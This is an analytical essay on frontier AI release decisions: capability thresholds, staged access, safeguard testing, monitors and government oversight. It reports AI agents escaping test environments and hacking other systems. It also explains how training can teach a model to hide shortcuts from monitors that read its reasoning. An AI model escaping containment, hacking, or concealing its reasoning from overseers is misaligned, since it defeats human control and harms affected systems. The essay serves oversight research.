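At Google DeepMind, experts compare the scores with the threat model and consider what outside testers found. They then conclude that the model has reached the capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that they "cannot rule out" that it has. The third conclusion applies when the evidence falls inside the company's safety margin, and it calls for the same safeguards as the first.

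The finding can be temporary. In 2025, Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, but further analysis convinced it that the model hadn't. The newer Gemini 3 Pro didn't even reach the alert threshold for weapons. But the company had revised its framework in the meantime, which it considered a better match to real-world harm. The revision may well have been an improvement, but outsiders can't tell how much of the change in results came from the model and how much from the rules. Google DeepMind could have shown this by reassessing the older model under the new rules.

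If a model has reached a misuse threshold, staff build safeguards and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's framework lists several things they may consider:

- how well the safeguards work in tests
- how likely people are to misuse the model or get round the safeguards, and what would happen if they did
- how many people will have access
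- what other public models can do, and how well protected they are
- how often similar misuse has happened before

For a model at a Critical Capability Level, staff also write a safety case, in which each claim needs its own evidence. In the example of a gang that attacks a hospital network, staff might argue that the public version refuses the steps the gang most needs help with, that monitoring catches most people who get past the refusals, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without the refusals or the monitoring.

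The claims about individual protections also have to be accurate when the protections are combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusals stop 90 of 100 capable attackers and monitoring catches 80% of attackers in general. The ten who get past the refusals are probably the most skilled, so monitoring might catch only three of them and miss seven. A careless developer would apply the 80% rate to those ten and conclude that only two get through. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer tested the second protection on people who had already beaten the first.

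Google DeepMind allows a public release only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk and any safety case. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. This is a serious omission, because a safety team that can only advise has much less influence than one that can block a release. Under OpenAI's more specific Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. That still leaves the decision with people who have a strong commercial interest in releasing the model. The same article notes that Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions, which partly addresses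 this problem.

Google DeepMind's framework also has two exceptions. The company may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function agrees. It also requires an acceptable level of residual misuse risk only for external releases, not for internal use. The second exception looks harder to justify now that an unreleased OpenAI model has broken into Hugging Face. Google DeepMind has separate rules for high-risk internal use, but those cover misalignment and AI research, so a model could be very good at hacking without triggering them.

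### Two Gemini decisions

The decisions on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon show how much can depend on the difference between "not reached" and "cannot rule out".

| Step | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 4 Argon (September and October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber finding | Alert threshold reached, capability threshold not reached | Reportedly could not rule out the capability threshold |
| Manipulation | Below the alert threshold | Assessed separately, with outside testing |
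| Response | Acceptable for release, with existing cyber safeguards kept as a precaution | Stronger safeguards before wide release |
| Access | Released | Vetted defenders first, then everyone |

Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its capability thresholds, so the model was acceptable for release under the company's rules. Gemini 3 Pro did set off the cyber alert, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had before it. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but got the same verdict, according to the model card quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies.

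An alert that goes off for every new model soon provides little information. Outsiders need an estimate of how far each model is from the capability threshold, even a rough one such as "probably two generations away". Without it, if four models received the same verdict, outsiders couldn't tell whether the fourth was nearly dangerous or still a long way off.

Google, by contrast, announced Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to trusted defenders in its Fairwind Program. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails. Google planned to strengthen its protections against cyber and weapons misuse before the broad release, and was still adjusting them with feedback from early testers. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses,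 scientists and consumers.

The staged release fits the reported "cannot rule out" finding but doesn't prove it, since a company may also release a model in stages to fix faults or please a government. Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon is slightly better evidence, because it covers tests of safeguards against cyber and weapons misuse but not manipulation. We would expect this if staff were worried about the cyber and weapons thresholds and thought the model was below the manipulation threshold. But this is only an inference, because Google DeepMind also keeps safeguards in place for models that haven't reached a threshold.

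Defenders had 13 days with Argon before everyone else. Even a short head start is useful for finding flaws. Zorz reports that the security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, in software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, but Google didn't say whether anyone had fixed it. Many organisations take months to install a fix, so 13 days is probably enough to find and report a lot of flaws but not for hospitals to fix them. A longer head start would help more, but it would also keep a useful model from everyone else for longer.

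### How Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access

Anthropic gave defenders more time. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. The programme, called Project Glasswing, let them use the model to secure their software. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that restrict the most dangerous uses by sending some requests to a weaker model.

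If a developer passes suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, an honest programmer whose question is flagged by mistake still gets an answer. False alarms therefore do less harm, and the developer can make the filter more sensitive. But a user may get a worse answer without understanding why, which matters if a security team is relying on the model to find every flaw.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and during development as well for one rated Critical. In February 2026 it treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. It combined safety training with automated monitoring and gave verified security professionals broader access. Google had applied much the same "cannot rule out"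 reasoning several months earlier.

All three companies now rely partly on trusted access, which loosens restrictions for users they have vetted. This concentrates the risk in fewer accounts. Suppose a programme admits 1,000 organisations with 50 users each, for a total of 50,000 accounts. If criminals take over one account in 10,000, they get five accounts with few restrictions. The developer can monitor 50,000 accounts much more closely than a hundred million, but this only helps if it keeps monitoring users after vetting them.

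### Testing the safeguards

Developers need to test safeguards separately, because they can assess a model's capabilities correctly and still misjudge how well they have protected it. Google DeepMind divides these tests into coverage and adversarial robustness. Coverage is how much of the harmful activity in the threat model the safeguards are meant to recognise. Adversarial robustness is how well they withstand deliberate attempts to get past them.

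To test coverage, evaluators need a list of what attackers would ask for. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using the scenarios from the threat model as test cases for safeguards. These scenarios specify an attacker, the techniques and the stages of the attack, so a team can check every stage. For example, a filter that recognises requests for ransomware may have no rule for a request to work out which hospital has the weakest network, although a ransomware gang could find that step the hardest.

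To test robustness, specialists called red teamers try to defeat the safeguards. They should record how serious each success is as well as the number of successes, because finding a method that works on every request matters much more than getting one vague paragraph out of a model. According to Zorz, internal and external red teams tested Argon's protections before the broad release.

A good result on either measure can hide a poor result on the other. Suppose a filter covers 90% of the harmful requests in a threat model and stops 98% of the attempts it covers. It lets through the uncovered 10% plus 2% of the rest, or 11.8% in total. Raising its robustness from 98% to 99.9% would reduce this only to about 10.1%, while raising its coverage from 90% to 99% would reduce it to about 3%. A developer that publishes only its success rate against red teamers could therefore leave out the larger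 source of failures.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the developer closes an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of getting through. With 20 accounts, the attacker gets 100 attempts and the chance rises to about 87%, even though the filter is the same. The risk therefore also depends on how easily someone can open a new account, so evaluators should test identity checks and account closures along with the model.

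A red team that finds nothing provides some reassurance. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 0.3%. But red teamers usually have a few weeks, while the public can keep trying for as long as the model is available. People can also share whatever works. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, continue the search after release, and Google DeepMind lists them among the safeguards it may use.

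#### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Google says monitors watch Argon's reasoning and actions and stop the model when necessary. This gives the company a chance to catch a harmful task that began with an innocent request, provided the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

Training can break the link between a model's written reasoning and its actions. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would then miss them. Developers can reduce this risk by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. They should also check the model's actions, since a command that deletes a file is visible whatever the model wrote beforehand.

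#### Safeguards for manipulation and stolen models

Safeguards against manipulation are harder to test. A request for malware usually contains some technical sign of its purpose, while a request for a moving message to an undecided voter could come from any campaign. Blocking such requests would also block many legitimate political messages. The harm may also depend on how many messages someone sends and to whom, so the more useful test is probably to plant a network of fake accounts and measure whether the company's investigators find it, and how long they take.

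None of this protects a stolen model, because a thief can remove the safeguards. For models at any of its misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+, which is meant to resist insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a government. The measures may include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. The company admits that governments might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but thinks stronger security would harm innovation too much, partly because automated defences could limit the damage. That is fairly optimistic for hospitals and small water companies, which may not have such defences.

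### When rivals have weaker safeguards

Google DeepMind may consider rival models when it decides whether residual risk is acceptable. Its security rules similarly allow it to accept lower protection against theft if that matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI has a comparable clause with more conditions.

The argument for this is reasonable. If anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict limits on a new one mostly inconvenience honest users and may push some of them towards the less safe model. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that the security landscape keeps changing, so an ability that is advanced today may soon be common. A developer that ignored this would end up restricting abilities that are already widely available elsewhere.

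The objection is that standards can slip across all developers. Suppose developer A's safeguards stop 99% of attackers, and developer B releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90%. A may argue that it can relax its safeguards to 90% without adding much risk, because attackers will use B's model anyway. B then has less reason to improve, and a third developer can cite both to justify weaker safeguards.

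A's argument is also weaker than it looks. If attackers try both models and the safeguards fail independently, about 11% of attackers succeed while A stays strict (1 − 0.99 × 0.90), and 19% succeed if A relaxes (1 − 0.90²). With five developers whose safeguards each stop 90% of attackers, about 41% succeed. The argument works only if the same attackers get past every developer's safeguards, or if B's model has no real safeguards.

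Developers could keep the clause but limit the damage by applying it only when a rival model is freely available without working protections, publishing the comparison, and ending the exception when the rival developer improves its safeguards or withdraws the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that some of its protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. That supports setting a common minimum, which competing companies are unlikely to agree on by themselves.

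### What governments can do

Governments began by testing models with the developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations of frontier systems to November 2023. This arrangement depends on goodwill, and developers have not always kept their promises of openness. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul to be open about how it evaluated safety.

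The United States moved towards stronger government oversight of model releases in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

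That description seems fair. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably not treat a government request as optional. Google took part in the voluntary process for Argon. It announced the model two days after President Trump had gathered AI executives to sign a joint safety agreement, according to the Israeli news site ynet (Ginzburg, 2026).

Government review could solve the problem of developers judging themselves, and governments can use classified knowledge about attackers that companies don't have. The American system's weakness is that outsiders can't see how it works. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still refusing to release details in early November. Without published criteria, developers can't know in advance what would get a model blocked,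 and the public can't tell whether a decision was based on test results or politics.

The European Commission has clearer legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained that month. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law exempts such tests as research. If they're right, European law has much the same gap as Google DeepMind's rule on internal use, since both focus on when a model reaches customers.

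Governments also depend on developers to tell them about problems. If Google DeepMind finds that a model has reached a threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities. The company decides whether a risk is unmitigated. The incident reports that California and New York require are more useful here because they have deadlines.

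### Whether recorded misuse matches the predictions

A decision to release a model relies on a prediction that harm will stay at an acceptable level. Google DeepMind says it may revise a model's risk assessment, safety case and safeguards after release if monitoring or incidents show that the prediction was wrong. The evidence for checking such predictions comes mainly from companies' own threat reports and from government agencies.

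Company reports are the most detailed, because developers can see what people asked for, but they cover only part of the problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025), for example, examined how government-backed groups used the Gemini web app. Such a study leaves out ordinary criminals, people using other companies' models, and anyone running an open model on their own computer. It also depends on investigators recognising who is behind an account.

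Still, such records support some threat models fairly well. The attempts that Rodriguez and colleagues studied confirm that attackers want help with many of the tasks that evaluators test. The influence operations that OpenAI found on its platform have mostly shown that short tests of persuasion are incomplete.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-driven attacks since September, which is the clearest evidence of a change. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that the agency did not consider the attacks novel and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

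| Prediction | What the records show so far |
|---|---|
| AI will make attacks cheaper and more frequent | Supported by the UK agency's report |
| AI will let attackers use new kinds of attack | Little sign of this in the attacks the agency described |
| Attackers will aim at critical infrastructure | Supported by the FBI warning, which concerns attempts |
| AI will cause severe harm through mass manipulation | No recorded case on that scale |

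The rise began in the same month that OpenAI released Astra, but the release may not be to blame. The British agency found that attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Attacks that used open models are not evidence of whether OpenAI or Google made the right decision on a closed one. Resold access is more relevant, because it means someone got past the checks on who may use a model, and trusted access depends on those checks.

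A rise in the number of banned accounts can also be misleading. If a company bans 50 accounts for phishing one year and 100 the next, misuse may have doubled, or investigators may have become twice as good at finding it. Companies could make the figures easier to interpret by publishing how many accounts they examined and what share of planted test accounts their investigators caught. If that share was 40% in both years, a real increase in misuse would be much more likely.

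Even accurate counts don't measure uplift. A threat report can show that a criminal used a model to write a phishing email, but not how many people the criminal would have fooled without it. To estimate that, investigators would need to compare similar criminal groups with and without access to a model, or at least look at how a group's speed and number of victims changed after it started using one.

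A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the safeguards are good enough. If someone started out thinking that a release was equally likely to carry a 5% or a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe, one quiet year would raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only about 51%, because a quiet year was likely either way (95% or 99.9%). Smaller incidents are more informative because there are more of them. If someone gets past a safeguard and is stopped by luck, the developer should revise its safety case, even if nobody was hurt.
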